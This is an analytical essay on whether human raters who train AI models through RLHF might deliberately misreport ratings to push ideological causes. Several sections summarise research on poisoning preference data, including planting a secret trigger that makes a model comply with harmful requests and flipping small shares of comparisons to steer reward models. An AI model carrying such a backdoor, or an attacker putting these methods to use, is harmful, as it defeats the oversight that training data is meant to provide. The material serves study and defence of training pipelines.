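# Deliberate ideological or activist misreporting by individual AI raters

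## What raters and red-teamers do, and what counts as deliberate misreporting

AI companies pay people to compare, grade and correct their models' answers, then train the models on those judgments. These people are generally called raters, though labeler, annotator and AI trainer are also common. Deliberate ideological misreporting means that a rater enters judgments they do not believe, in order to move a model toward a political or moral cause. This is a concern partly because so many people use the models. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has more than 900 million users and is trained partly on the judgments of contractors, some of whom presumably hold strong views about politics, religion or AI itself.

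There is little direct evidence that raters deliberately misreport to advance a cause. It is therefore important to know what their job consists of and to define deliberate misreporting strictly, because people give bad ratings for many other reasons.

### One rating task

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a report for the technology news site 404 Media, describes a program, known inside OpenAI as Project Lily, in which hundreds of contractors read people's conversations with ChatGPT and judge the chatbot's replies. The report draws on leaked instruction guides, internal chat channels and real user prompts. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review, and *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) points to a notice in Google's Gemini that humans review some saved chats.

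A Lily contractor opens a dashboard, picks a task and sees a real user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation around it. The username is removed, but a short summary of what the person has used ChatGPT for may appear above the prompt. The contractor summarizes what they think the user wants, then rates and critiques a set of answers from ChatGPT. According to one of the guides, an excellent response should "understand the user’s intent" and "provide helpful and accurate assistance" in a clear, natural and suitably warm style. The rating scale has seven points, according to *ChatGPT-Daten* (2026), in which the German IT firm ctsd summarizes the reporting.

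Much of the grading in OpenAI's Project Lily concerns ChatGPT's manner. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), reviewers look for flattery, condescension, emojis and "AI-speak", and they mark ChatGPT down for posing as a person, as in a reply that begins "as a chef, I like to...". One reviewer told the publication that the rules keep changing and often conflict. Tech Times UK also reports that Lily reviewers do not grade accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes, which suggests that other teams check the facts. If so, a Lily reviewer with an ideological agenda could reward a tone or a framing but would have little authority to judge what is true.

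In an invented example of the kind an accuracy team might get, a user asks how late in pregnancy abortion is legal in their state. The state's statute sets a limit of fifteen weeks, with an exception where the pregnancy seriously endangers the patient's health. Answer A gives the limit and the exception. Answer B gives the limit but says there are no exceptions. The rater's only question is which answer is more accurate. The right response is A, and anyone who has looked up the statute knows it. The task might go to a general rater or to a lawyer. *Humans in the AI loop*, an explainer from the London advocacy group Privacy International, describes both general and specialist labelers, and gives lawyers who label legal responses as an example of specialists.

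### From the rating to the model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic procedure, which OpenAI researchers used to turn the language model GPT-3 into a system that followed instructions. They hired about 40 contractors, whom they chose with a screening test. The contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked answers that the model had produced, on about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking can be broken down into preference comparisons, which record which of two answers a rater judged better. A ranking of four answers gives six comparisons.

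The comparisons train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score. Training adjusts the model so that the answer the rater preferred gets the higher score. The gap between two scores usually represents the probability that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring answer, which is 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as the gap widens. If a rater picks A in the abortion task, the adjustment raises A's score relative to B's. Each adjustment is normally tiny, but patterns in the raters' choices add up over thousands of comparisons, and the reward model may come to score legal answers that mention exceptions above those that leave them out.

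In the last stage, the language model writes answers to new prompts (about 31,000 in 2022), the reward model scores each answer, and the algorithm pushes the language model toward answers that score well. No human labels these prompts. The reward model stands in for the raters, so a rater's verdict on an answer about abortion law can affect an answer about tenancy law that no rater read. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

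Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their model is aligned with the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and researchers. The word "stated" matters because the algorithm receives only what the rater entered, not what the rater thought, so a deliberately false preference for response B produces the same data as an honest one.

The same researchers also ran a small test of whether the result reflected the quirks of the people who had trained the model. They showed the model's answers to contractors who had produced no training data, and these contractors preferred them to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the original labelers did. This is mildly reassuring, but we can learn little from it about divisive topics such as abortion, because the comparison was with a raw GPT-3 that often failed to follow instructions at all, which nearly everybody dislikes. The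 researchers themselves said that questions on which people disagree needed more work.

A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model. It uses the same records, each with a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, to adjust the language model directly so that the preferred answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. These changes are measured against a frozen copy of the model from before this training, which keeps the model from changing too much to fit the raters' preferences. In the abortion task, a vote for B, even a false one, would make the model slightly more likely to write text like B, and engineers would have no separate scoring model to inspect.

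The claim that Lily's ratings follow either route is an inference. Cox describes contractors training ChatGPT to flatter less, while Tech Times UK calls the program evaluation. The two uses differ because a rating that a company uses only for evaluation affects the model indirectly, through staff who read the results and decide what to change or release.

Besides comparing answers, some raters write ideal answers that the model learns to imitate. Others write rubrics, which are grading checklists with items such as "states the fifteen-week limit" or "mentions the health exception". Another model may apply a rubric many thousands of times. Red-teamers try to make the model misbehave, for instance by coaxing it into giving false legal advice, so that the company can fix the failure.

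### Misreporting depends on the question

A rater deliberately misreports when they give an answer they do not believe is the right answer to the question asked, in order to change the model. For example, a rater who opposes abortion may want the chatbot to discourage it. If the question is "Which answer do you prefer?" and they choose B, they are answering truthfully, because they do prefer B. That answer may be bad to train a model on, but the fault lies with whoever chose the question. If the question is "Which answer is more accurate?" and the same rater chooses B again, despite having checked the statute and found that A is more accurate, that is deliberate misreporting.

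The click also doesn't show which political cause the rater supports. A supporter of abortion rights might choose B too, to make the law look crueler than it is.

Raters can also misreport their preferences, usually by exaggerating them. Suppose raters compare the tone of the two answers on a seven-point scale, from A being far better to B being far better. A rater who finds B slightly better gives it the most extreme score, expecting that colleagues will lean toward A and that only an extreme score will bring the average to where they want it. The rater does prefer B, but knows that the score overstates how much.

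A way of combining reports is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies this idea to RLHF, where a labeler misreports by supplying data as if their preferences differed from their true ones. The training procedure is strategyproof if no labeler can get a model they like better by doing this, whatever data the others supply. A weaker version allows a small gain of up to ε. The definition covers a labeler's whole pattern of preferences. It excludes flipping single labels after the fact, because including flips would make it hard to distinguish strategy from the correction of noise.

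That choice is too narrow here, though it makes sense for proving theorems. A single knowing lie about one statute should count as deliberate misreporting, even if the rater is honest for the rest of the year. The formal setting also treats labelers as a sample of the population whose preferences the model should serve, so it has no obvious place for questions with a right answer.

In practice, the question raters are asked includes the labeling guidelines, the written rules for how to judge. Suppose a Lily reviewer likes it when ChatGPT talks as though it had a kitchen of its own, and thinks the rule against this is silly. If they apply the rule anyway, they are honest. If they know what the rule requires but give the reply top marks in the hope that the habit will survive, they are misreporting. This is true even if they would happily defend their taste in public, because OpenAI didn't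 ask for it.

It is much harder to show that a rater deliberately misreported when the rules conflict, as the reviewer in the Tech Times UK account said they often do, because a rater who follows whichever rule suits them may still be reading the guide reasonably. It is also harder when the question is loose, such as "Which response is better?", because a partisan can sincerely answer along party lines. Loose wording therefore reduces misreporting without reducing the influence of raters' politics, and a company that looked only for liars could miss much of that influence.

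### What it is not

Several other things can put a B in the record where an A belongs.

Sincere slant is the behavior most similar to deliberate misreporting. A rater has read for years in their movement's press that doctors are too afraid of prosecution ever to use the health exception. They conclude that B describes how the law works in practice, so they mark B as more accurate. They are wrong about the statute, and their politics have a lot to do with it, but they have reported what they believe.

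A careless rater isn't expressing a view. The rater sees "fifteen weeks" at the top of both answers, assumes they are equally good and picks the shorter. Working conditions encourage this. In a Guardian article on Google's raters, which the sociologist Antonio Casilli reposted under the title *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), one worker's time limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15, and in that time she had to read, fact-check and rate around 500 words per response. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, from the Communications Workers of America, surveyed 160 American data workers. Of those who worked to an estimated time per task, more than half felt that it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. A union has an interest in such findings, but if they are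 even roughly right, hurried errors are common in the data, and any ideological lies are mixed in with a great many mistakes.

Some raters cheat for pay by pasting both answers into a chatbot and submitting its verdict as their own. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, found several contractors on OpenAI projects who had lost their jobs for using AI in this work. One of them explained, "I just needed a little boost". Raters who cheat this way misreport who did the judging, but unlike activists, they don't care which answer wins.

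Sabotage, by contrast, is deliberate misreporting, but its aim is to make the model worse. A saboteur chooses an answer because it is wrong, whatever the subject of the task. One contractor who spoke to Cox described doing this. An activist has to be more careful than a saboteur, because a model that is bad at everything is no use to a cause. They would want the model to stay competent and believable while being biased on their subject.

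Open protest involves no false report. A protester given the abortion task leaves it blank and writes in the comment box that no company should be training a machine to advise on this. Real protests by raters have mostly concerned the job itself. In 2023 a contract worker for Appen, a data-labeling company, wrote to the US Congress that the pace of work would make Google's chatbot Bard "faulty" and "dangerous", according to the article that Casilli reposted. In 2024, according to Privacy International, 97 data labelers, content moderators and AI workers in Nairobi sent an open letter to President Biden about their treatment. These people wanted to change how AI companies behave, and some may have felt as strongly as any activist, but they argued their case publicly instead of misreporting their judgments in the training data.

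Real raters will not always fit one of these descriptions. Someone who badly wants B to be right may skim the statute, find one ambiguous phrase and stop reading. It is hard to say whether they believe what they then enter, and they may not know themselves. The written critique in a job like Lily's helps only a little, because an honest partisan and a liar can both write that the law has no exceptions. Checking the statute would show that the claim is false, but not whether the rater knew it was.

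## Three views of how much a committed rater matters

Suppose a rater lies about the abortion statute whenever it comes up. Security researchers think such a rater could change a model, while AI companies mostly talk as though one person could not. Other researchers worry more about honest raters and whoever writes their instructions. Almost none of these people had political activists in mind, so applying their views to activists requires some inference.

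### A determined rater can move a model

Security researchers usually ask what an attacker could do before they ask whether any attacker exists. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) imagine an "adversarial annotator" who ranks harmful text too high to steer the model. In an earlier version (2023), they stressed the importance of "trusted human preference datasets". To demonstrate the attack, they reversed selected rankings so that a model learned to write longer answers, which cost more to produce, while its safety training stayed intact. Long answers are not political, but an activist would also want to change one behavior while the rest of the model looked normal.

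*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), by a group with several of the same members, describes more fully how such a person might operate. The attacker can sign up on a crowdwork platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, get a job through an outsourcing firm, or bribe people who already have one. The attacker can then reverse preference comparisons but cannot rewrite the answers being compared. The number of reversals is also limited, because fake accounts and bribes cost money.

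This attacker wants to promote or demote a target, such as a kind of answer. Wu and colleagues measure promotion by the probability that the trained reward model scores the target at least as high as a randomly drawn alternative. Demotion means lowering that probability. One of their examples is a person who wants to stop a chatbot from giving vaccine information when users ask about an infectious disease. This is the closest example in either paper to an ideological rater.

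Their case rests on the claims that an attacker may need very few false labels and that nobody can reliably spot them. In their most extreme result, reversing 0.3% of the comparisons gave nearly complete success, though other tasks took more. Preferences have no right answer, so a reviewer who sees an odd one cannot tell a lie from an unusual taste, and even manual screening "cannot reliably identify poisoned instances".

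The claim about screening is convincing for questions of tone but much weaker for the abortion task, where a reviewer can look up the statute. However, questions of tone are also where an activist has the least need to lie, because a partisan who is asked for a preference can often answer truthfully.

A rater also has less freedom than most attackers in these experiments, since the company normally decides which comparisons each rater sees. Wu and colleagues consider an attacker who knows and can change only part of the data, which is closer to a rater's position. Some jobs also let the rater choose the subject. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites early work at Anthropic in which evaluators talked with a model about anything they liked. A malicious evaluator could have repeatedly used a particular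 phrase and preferred the harmful answer each time, so that the model learned to misbehave whenever the phrase appeared.

The survey by Casper and colleagues lists "Individual human evaluators can poison data" as a separate problem, because RLHF needs many evaluators and some of them may be compromised. This is a useful reply to the view that a larger workforce is safer, since adding raters reduces each one's influence but also makes it more likely that one of them is hostile.

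The survey gives this view only qualified support, however. It says it is unclear how feasible such attacks are. It also classes the problem as "tractable", meaning that a company could deal with it without giving up RLHF, and suggests better evaluator selection and quality assurance as remedies. It reserves the label "fundamental" for other difficulties, such as the fact that people cannot judge very hard tasks.

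### One rater disappears among many

People mostly assume that a single activist rater cannot matter, and companies' statements on other subjects reflect this assumption. Nobody appears to have argued for it at length in print.

Google has come closest to stating this view. It replied to the Guardian's 2025 article on its raters that their ratings are "one of many aggregated data points" that help it measure its systems, and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". The reply is reposted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. According to Android Authority, a Google spokesperson, Shira McNamara, gave TechCrunch nearly the same explanation in December 2024. Google also says that the ratings people give its search results help it test changes but don't directly affect where a page appears.

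None of these statements was about raters with an agenda. The 2024 statement answered a worry that a policy change would lower the quality of ratings on technical subjects, and the 2025 one appeared in an article about working conditions. The statements also combine two claims. The first is that Google pools the ratings, which would dilute any one rater's influence. The second is that Google uses the ratings to measure models and not to train them, which would protect a model even if there were only ten raters, except where bad measurements misled the staff. The second claim cannot be true of raters in general, because in the procedure that Ouyang and colleagues described, the raters' comparisons are the training data.

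The workforce is large. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. An organizer who works with Google's raters estimated in The Nation (2025) that between seven and ten contracting firms may together supply Google with up to 12,000 AI workers.

These companies also check the work and can replace the workers. Some contractors on OpenAI projects review other contractors. Mercor, which hires people for such projects, told Cox that it invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately removes any expert it confirms has used AI for a task. Mercor was talking about chatbot use, though, and it is only a guess that the same checks would detect a political slant.

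The plainest statement of this view comes from the contractor who told Cox about deliberately choosing the worst answers. The contractor was not sure how much difference it made, given the "hundreds of other people" who were also rating. That doubt is notable coming from a saboteur, but it is weak evidence, because raters cannot see what the model learned from their work.

The best technical support for this view comes from researchers who were trying to attack RLHF. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), they corrupted a reward model by poisoning as little as 0.5% of the data, but the attack survived the last stage of RLHF only at higher and "likely impractical" rates. They suggested that RLHF "might be inherently robust to small amounts of poisoned annotations", and called for tests on larger models. Their attack was meant to plant a secret trigger that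 would make a model comply with any harmful request. That is a far more drastic change than a slight tilt on one subject, and their result doesn't settle whether the slight tilt would need less poisoned data.

One could combine these points to argue that a committed rater matters little. In the abortion task, nearly all the other raters read the statute and pick A, so they outvote the activist. A reviewer notices that one rater keeps getting the law wrong and removes them. The remaining false labels are too few to affect the trained model.

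This argument is persuasive as long as other people rate the same material. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a short course on what survey research can teach AI developers, put the usual number of labels per item in large projects at around three. An activist may therefore face only two other raters on any one item. If a company collects only one label per item, nobody can outvote the activist on that item, and only other raters' labels on similar items can dilute the activist's influence.

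### Honest raters and rule-writers matter more

In March 2023 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, whether a model's bias could be separated from the bias of the company's employees. Altman replied that he was "most nervous about" the bias of "the human feedback raters". Eckman and colleagues are among those who still quote the remark, which on its own could be read as a warning about infiltrators.

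Altman then talked about hiring in the interview. OpenAI was still working out how to select raters, how to verify that they were a representative sample and how to use different ones for different places, and he said the company understood this part least well. He added, as a dig, that you clearly wouldn't want all your labels to come from students at elite American universities. He didn't mention anyone lying, and seemed to be nervous about sincere raters who happened to agree with each other.

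Some evidence supported that worry at the time. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, a talk on her Stanford research, Santurkar (2023) compared nine language models with American poll respondents on about 1,500 questions. Models tuned on human feedback had moved toward the opinions of more liberal and more educated Americans. The shift somewhat matched the little public information about the contractors who gave the feedback, hardly any of whom were over 65. Santurkar said the cause was hard to determine. All the models were older than GPT-4.

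She also found that one tuned model gave almost the same answer every time to questions that people in any group would answer differently. She suspected that it was giving only a group's dominant opinion. If training does the same to raters' opinions, a majority of raters would have more than their share of influence, and a lone activist with an unusual opinion would have less.

Researchers who study annotators' social position go further and object to the idea that there is always a correct label. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on how people label data. It discusses a study of Twitter posts from vulnerable communities in Chicago, in which student annotators consistently saw less aggression than community members did. The community members flagged more posts because they wanted to protect their neighbors. Both groups labeled the posts sincerely,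 but models trained on the two sets of labels would presumably learn to classify aggression differently.

Munir and colleagues also argue that annotators often put the client's values ahead of their own judgment, because platforms refuse to pay for labels that depart from the instructions. On their account, clients produce agreement among annotators "through the refusal to pay for dissent". If this is right, the most common insincere label comes from someone hiding their opinion to get paid, rather than from an activist promoting one. Munir and colleagues therefore blame the way institutions design the work, not the annotators.

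The people who write the instructions for raters can also influence the data. Casper and colleagues call the choice of instructions "a second layer of arbitrary choice", on top of the choice of raters, and in 2023 they knew of no public research on its effects. They also note that OpenAI had selected evaluators for agreement with its researchers' judgments. Even small design decisions can change the labels without any rater lying. In an experiment that Eckman and colleagues describe, the share of items labeled offensive ranged from 52% to 59% across five designs of a labeling task, and the share labeled hate speech ranged from 27% to 34%.

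The case is strongest when the rule is slanted. Suppose the guideline is that answers about abortion law should give the time limit and leave exceptions for a follow-up question. Every rater who follows it will mark down answer A for mentioning the health exception. A lone liar has to overcome both dilution by other raters and review. Neither corrects a slanted guideline, because all the raters push the same way and reviewers make the problem worse by enforcing the guideline.

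None of these writers calls lying raters harmless or a distraction. Casper and colleagues list biased evaluators and malicious ones side by side. Eckman and colleagues name motivated misreporting as a problem in surveys and ask whether labels suffer from the same problems. Their emphasis suggests that they would first examine the makeup of the rater pool and the rating instructions. But even if slant from those sources matters more overall, deliberate misreporting could matter more on a single subject that an activist cares about.

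### Where the views part

The views differ first over raters' motives, and only then over technical questions. Wu and colleagues assume an attacker, as security researchers normally do, and ask what that attacker could achieve. Munir and colleagues describe workers who are trying not to lose their pay. Both kinds of people may exist, and how much committed raters matter depends on how many people with a cause would put up with the job long enough to use it.

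They also measure one rater's share of the data against different totals. OpenAI's projects have ten thousand contractors, Project Lily has hundreds, and a single item may have three labels. Headcounts can also mislead because some raters do far more work than others and some subjects come up rarely.

The conflict is more direct over how many false labels are needed. Wu and colleagues report that their poisoned reward models had a significant effect on the language models trained with them, while *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* found that the effect of small amounts of poisoned data did not carry over to the language model. The attacks differed in method and aim, and neither was meant to give a model a political slant. Someone who worries mainly about guidelines could accept either result, since a slanted guideline also affects the labels of honest raters.

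Finally, they disagree about what review catches. Wu and colleagues think that screening cannot reliably find false preferences, while Casper and colleagues think that quality assurance can deal with malicious evaluators. Munir and colleagues fear that quality control already catches too much and penalizes honest people for being unusual. What review catches depends largely on what the reviewer compares a label with. A reviewer who checks it only against other raters' labels would flag anyone in the minority, including a rater who is right.

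## Who would seek this work in order to steer a model, and whether they could get it

Many people want to change what chatbots say about a cause, and in 2026 several groups were openly organizing to do so. Someone with that aim could probably get a rating job. But none of these groups is known to have asked its supporters to take one, and most activists could do more for their cause in other ways. Misreporting is more likely to come from a rater who took the job for the money and later sees a chance to help a cause than from someone who took the job to steer a model.

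### Campaigns that already try to shape models

Animal advocates have the clearest plan for moving models toward a view. UNCHAINEDTV's *AI & Animals* (2026), an April article promoting a documentary of the same name, recommends giving ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini a thumbs up for writing something sympathetic to animals and a thumbs down for treating them with indifference. It also encourages supporters to publish pro-animal articles and videos, which AI companies may collect as training data. Two groups, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning and Sentient Futures, were running a writing contest for the same purpose.

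In a discussion published with the article, the philosopher Peter Singer urged viewers to press AI companies for ethical codes that cover animals, and to turn to legislators if the companies refused. Constance Li of Sentient Futures warned that AI labs filter out propaganda and obviously AI-written text. She suggested that writers ask a chatbot to read their page aloud to check that the companies' software can read it.

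All of this is honest. A vegan who gives a thumbs up to an answer that takes fish welfare seriously does like the answer, even if a campaign suggested the rating. The vegan would be misreporting if they flagged an accurate answer about farming as false because it might reassure people who eat meat.

Another proposal, written for AI safety funders, recommended placing advertisements on the platforms and forums that raters use, with links to short guides on how raters' choices affect powerful AI systems. Its author thought this would scale better than placing a few AI safety advocates in rating jobs, but conceded that any change in raters' behavior might be impossible to verify and that raters might see the campaign as ideological interference.

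In the proposal's example, a user who claims to be writing science fiction asks how a virus could spread through air conditioning. One answer is cautious, the other describes airflow and real cases, and the rater must decide which is more helpful. The same advertisement could lead two raters to choose the cautious answer for different reasons. A rater it had persuaded that caution is more helpful would be answering honestly, while one who still found the other answer more helpful would be misreporting.

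Other campaigners want to make models worse. Poison Fountain, which started in January 2026, asks website owners to hide links to corrupted data in their pages so that AI companies' crawlers will collect it. The data is computer code with logic errors and other bugs. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes the project's website: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous member told The Register, a technology news site, that the people behind the project work for major American AI companies. If that is true, they chose to attack through the open web even though they may have had some access from the inside.

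By August a Reddit group devoted to data poisoning had 46,000 followers, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Groups of this kind once got a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from the same month, describes the movement as growing. Following a Reddit group takes little effort, so the number of people who actually plant false text may be far smaller.

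These campaigns show that the motive exists, but they are poor evidence of whether groups place members in rating jobs, because a group doing so would have strong reason to keep it secret, whereas a campaign has to advertise to find supporters.

### Getting hired

The companies that supply raters hire many people. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a listing on a commercial job board, counted 4,968 open positions on December 5, 2026. About 96% were remote, and the median advertised pay was $50 an hour. Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it had hired 30,000 contractors in the previous year, about 80% of them based in the United States. Applicants submit a form, an AI system interviews them about their field, and Mercor's staff then review the interview. If one in a thousand of those contractors were willing to lie for a cause, that would be thirty people, though they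 would have different causes and work on different projects.

Recruiters also approach people who never thought of applying, including at least one critic of the work. Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) describes how Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, has courted journalists across the United States. One recent graduate heard from a recruiter through her university's job portal. Celia Hack, a radio reporter in Kansas, got a similar message on LinkedIn. Instead of applying, she posted a screenshot on Twitter and mocked the offer to pay her for helping to make her own job obsolete.

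A writer in New Zealand did take such a job, at a large data-annotation company, and described it in The Spinoff's *I spent 18 months training generative AI* (2025). This is the closest case on record to a person with an agenda taking the work. The writer was "horrified and fascinated" by generative AI in early 2024 and, after receiving a mass recruitment message on LinkedIn, applied out of what they call a "know-your-enemy impulse". They sent a CV, verified their identity, watched an onboarding video, read long guides on rating answers and took an online test. The process took seven or eight hours, and the company paid US$350 for it.

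The writer does not report distorting any ratings. They seem to have been conscientious, since their team leader told them their work was good but too slow. The case shows that someone hostile to AI could get this work, but it is no evidence that such a person would then misreport.

None of these accounts mentions asking applicants about their politics or their opinion of AI, and an activist could easily lie if asked. The tests check whether people can do the work, so a capable activist would pass them. For specialist jobs, a degree in law or medicine would help an activist as much as anyone else.

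People whom a company has rejected or banned can try to use someone else's account. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* investigated a black market in accounts on Outlier and similar platforms. Signing up requires a name, an address, a phone number, an identity document and tax details. Account dealers recruit residents of rich countries to supply these, then have the work done elsewhere, often in Kenya, through a connection that appears to be in the resident's country. The account's owner and the worker share the pay. One dealer said he set up ten false accounts a day. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* found at least 100 Facebook groups offering such accounts.

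The market for Outlier accounts exists because Outlier pays more in some countries than in others. There is no evidence that anyone has used it for political purposes. An activist who already lives in a country where Outlier pays well would mainly want extra accounts to return after a ban, or to supply a larger share of the ratings by working under several names.

Buying an account is also unreliable. AlgorithmWatch's reporters paid one seller $70, then $30 more. They gave up when he demanded a further $50, and never received the account. Another man complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Outlier told the reporters that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it promptly investigates suspicious accounts. It did not directly answer when they asked whether it could be certain that the people who sign up are the ones doing the work.

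### Little control over the work

Raters who get hired may not get tasks that matter to their cause. On the New Zealand writer's first project, raters searched for copyright-free images and wrote questions about them, along with ideal answers. A typical question was how two members of a royal family tree were related. The client was anonymous. Outlier doesn't disclose its clients either, so a rater who wanted to change one company's chatbot might spend months improving a competitor's.

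The company then moved the writer between teams and projects. Instructions changed without warning, and work that managers had promised would last for weeks could end within days. An activist who happened to get a project on abortion law might lose it before finishing the training.

Ordinary raters may also never get to rate some of the most relevant conversations. One Outlier contributor told Nieman Lab that she had to flag explicit or sensitive chats instead of rating them. Cox reported that a guide for OpenAI's Project Lily tells reviewers to escalate tasks "with potential safety concerns". A question about the legal limit for abortion might or might not count as sensitive under such rules. But Outlier's journalists check answers on health, so raters do see some of the subjects that activists care about.

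A patient activist could look for jobs that name their subject. A Mercor job listed on AITraining.jobs, *Bilingual German Generalist Expert*, offered $48 to $52 an hour for writing and classifying German prompts that test how models handle sensitive topics. Project Lily's reviewers pick their own tasks but see the user's prompt only afterwards, so they can do little to choose by subject unless the task's label reveals it.

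The risk of dismissal is hard to judge. A contractor on OpenAI projects told Cox that using AI was "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". This is one person's impression, but if it is right, an occasional slanted rating is unlikely to end a job quickly. However, at the New Zealand writer's company, reviewers checked every task before the client got it, and managers threatened to remove people from projects if their quality or speed fell too low.

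### Whether the job is worth an activist's time

Suppose an activist is deciding whether to become a rater. Let *p* be the chance that their false ratings change the model as they wish, *V* the value they place on that change and *c* the cost to them, measured in the same units as *V*. The job is worth taking if

*p* × *V* > *c*.

For some causes *V* is enormous. Singer estimates that AI-run factory farms could come to control the lives of perhaps 200 billion vertebrate animals a year. Someone who takes that figure seriously could decide that a very small chance of success justifies months of dull work, which is one reason not to dismiss the motive as irrational.

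But a large *V* also makes every other way of bringing about the same change more attractive, including writing articles or lobbying OpenAI if those could work. *V* can explain why someone acts at all, but whether they choose rating over another method depends on *p* and *c*.

An activist would have to put in much more time than they would spend on the cause itself. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a British rater, John, who did about 36 hours of paid work in three months, plus 12 hours of unpaid training. He once spent two hours preparing for a project that never happened. The New Zealand writer's pay started at $40 an hour and fell in steps to $25, then to around $14 once a set number of minutes on a task had passed.

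In an invented example, an activist who could earn $30 an hour elsewhere takes a rating job at $20. They work for 200 hours and complete two tasks an hour, or 400 in all. If one task in 200 concerns abortion law, they get two chances to lie about it. They have given up $2,000 in earnings, or $1,000 per lie, and the work is also boring. They don't know whether either rating will be used to train a model, or which company's model it would be.

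Publishing text takes far less effort. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page with a made-up ranking of technology reporters by how well they ate hot dogs. Within a day, leading chatbots were repeating it. The speed suggests that they found the page through a web search rather than learning the ranking in training, so the effect may not have outlasted the page. To get text into the training data, writers also have to get past the companies' filters. Even so, a writer can choose the subject and publish repeatedly without anyone's permission.

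One person's lobbying is unlikely to succeed, but success would have a larger effect than misreporting. If a company agreed to put animal welfare in its labeling guidelines, every rater on the project would have to apply the new rule, and the activist would not have to lie. Singer points out that early AI systems were biased against particular ethnic groups and that codes of ethics now try to prevent this. An activist can reasonably hope that a similar campaign for animals might work.

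Feedback buttons take almost no effort to use, and the feedback can affect training. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) notes that OpenAI used ChatGPT users' reports of false answers, along with other comparisons, to train reward models that made GPT-4 less likely to invent facts. Users can also ask about abortion law as often as they like, which raters normally can't do. By May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes showed users two answers and asked which they preferred, as it might ask a rater.

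The buttons are a weak tool for steering a model because so many other people can press them. Outsiders also do not know how much weight OpenAI gives to any one user. Few people seem to use the buttons for a cause. In May 2023 Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, of whom 76% had given a thumbs up or down. Among the 152 who had written comments, expressing social or ethical concerns was the least common main reason. The sample was not representative and consisted of early users. Cooper and Zafiroglu also argue that the design discourages collective feedback, because each user responds alone and cannot discuss an answer with others. A campaign like the animal advocates' therefore has to organize outside ChatGPT.

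Rating is therefore not worth the effort for most activists, but it makes more sense for a specialist. For example, a lawyer who opposes abortion might earn good money grading legal answers for a company and see relevant statutes every week. The company would probably trust the lawyer's judgment on a point of law more than a stranger's thumbs down. Secrecy also helps, because a company that reads about a public campaign can discount the feedback it produces, but it has no such warning about the lawyer.

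### People who take the job for other reasons

Most raters seem to need the money. Futurism cites a study led by the labor researcher Tim Newman in which about 86% of data workers had struggled to pay their bills in the past year, and nearly a quarter relied on public assistance. One woman with an Ivy League doctorate was living on food stamps when she applied for a Mercor job at $55 an hour. The journalists who spoke to Nieman Lab took the work because newspaper jobs and freelance assignments had become scarce.

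Some of these people will have strong political views. They would have worked the 200 hours anyway, so they lose no earnings by telling the two lies in the invented example, and risk only dismissal. By the time a relevant task arrives, they also know the guidelines and have some idea of what reviewers notice. They can give in to a moment of temptation on a single task about a subject they care about, without the plan and months of patience an infiltrator needs. At a reasonable guess, there are therefore more opportunists than infiltrators, although nobody has counted either.

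Needing the money also discourages them. A rater who depends on the job for rent has more to lose than an activist with savings, and might keep to the guidelines for that reason. The New Zealand writer had come to depend on the income and stayed for 18 months despite thinking the work helped AI companies do harm. They left because they could not face another unpaid training session.

Other raters might lie with little hope of changing anything. In an article on Stuff (2026), academics compare data poisoning with Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her seat on an Alabama bus, and with hotel workers who put salt in the sugar bowls during labor disputes. The hotel workers are the closer parallel, because Parks acted in public and her example started a boycott, while a false rating is secret and inspires nobody. But a rater who resents AI companies might enjoy giving one anyway, much as people vote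 even when they know their one vote will not decide the election.

For someone like this, *p* hardly matters, so proof that one rater has no influence would not stop them. But they would probably be less dangerous than a strategist, because someone who is venting has no reason to save their lies for the tasks where lying would most help a cause, or to keep the rest of their work accurate so that reviewers trust them. Venting can easily turn into plain sabotage, which one contractor has admitted to.

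### How to find out how common the motive is

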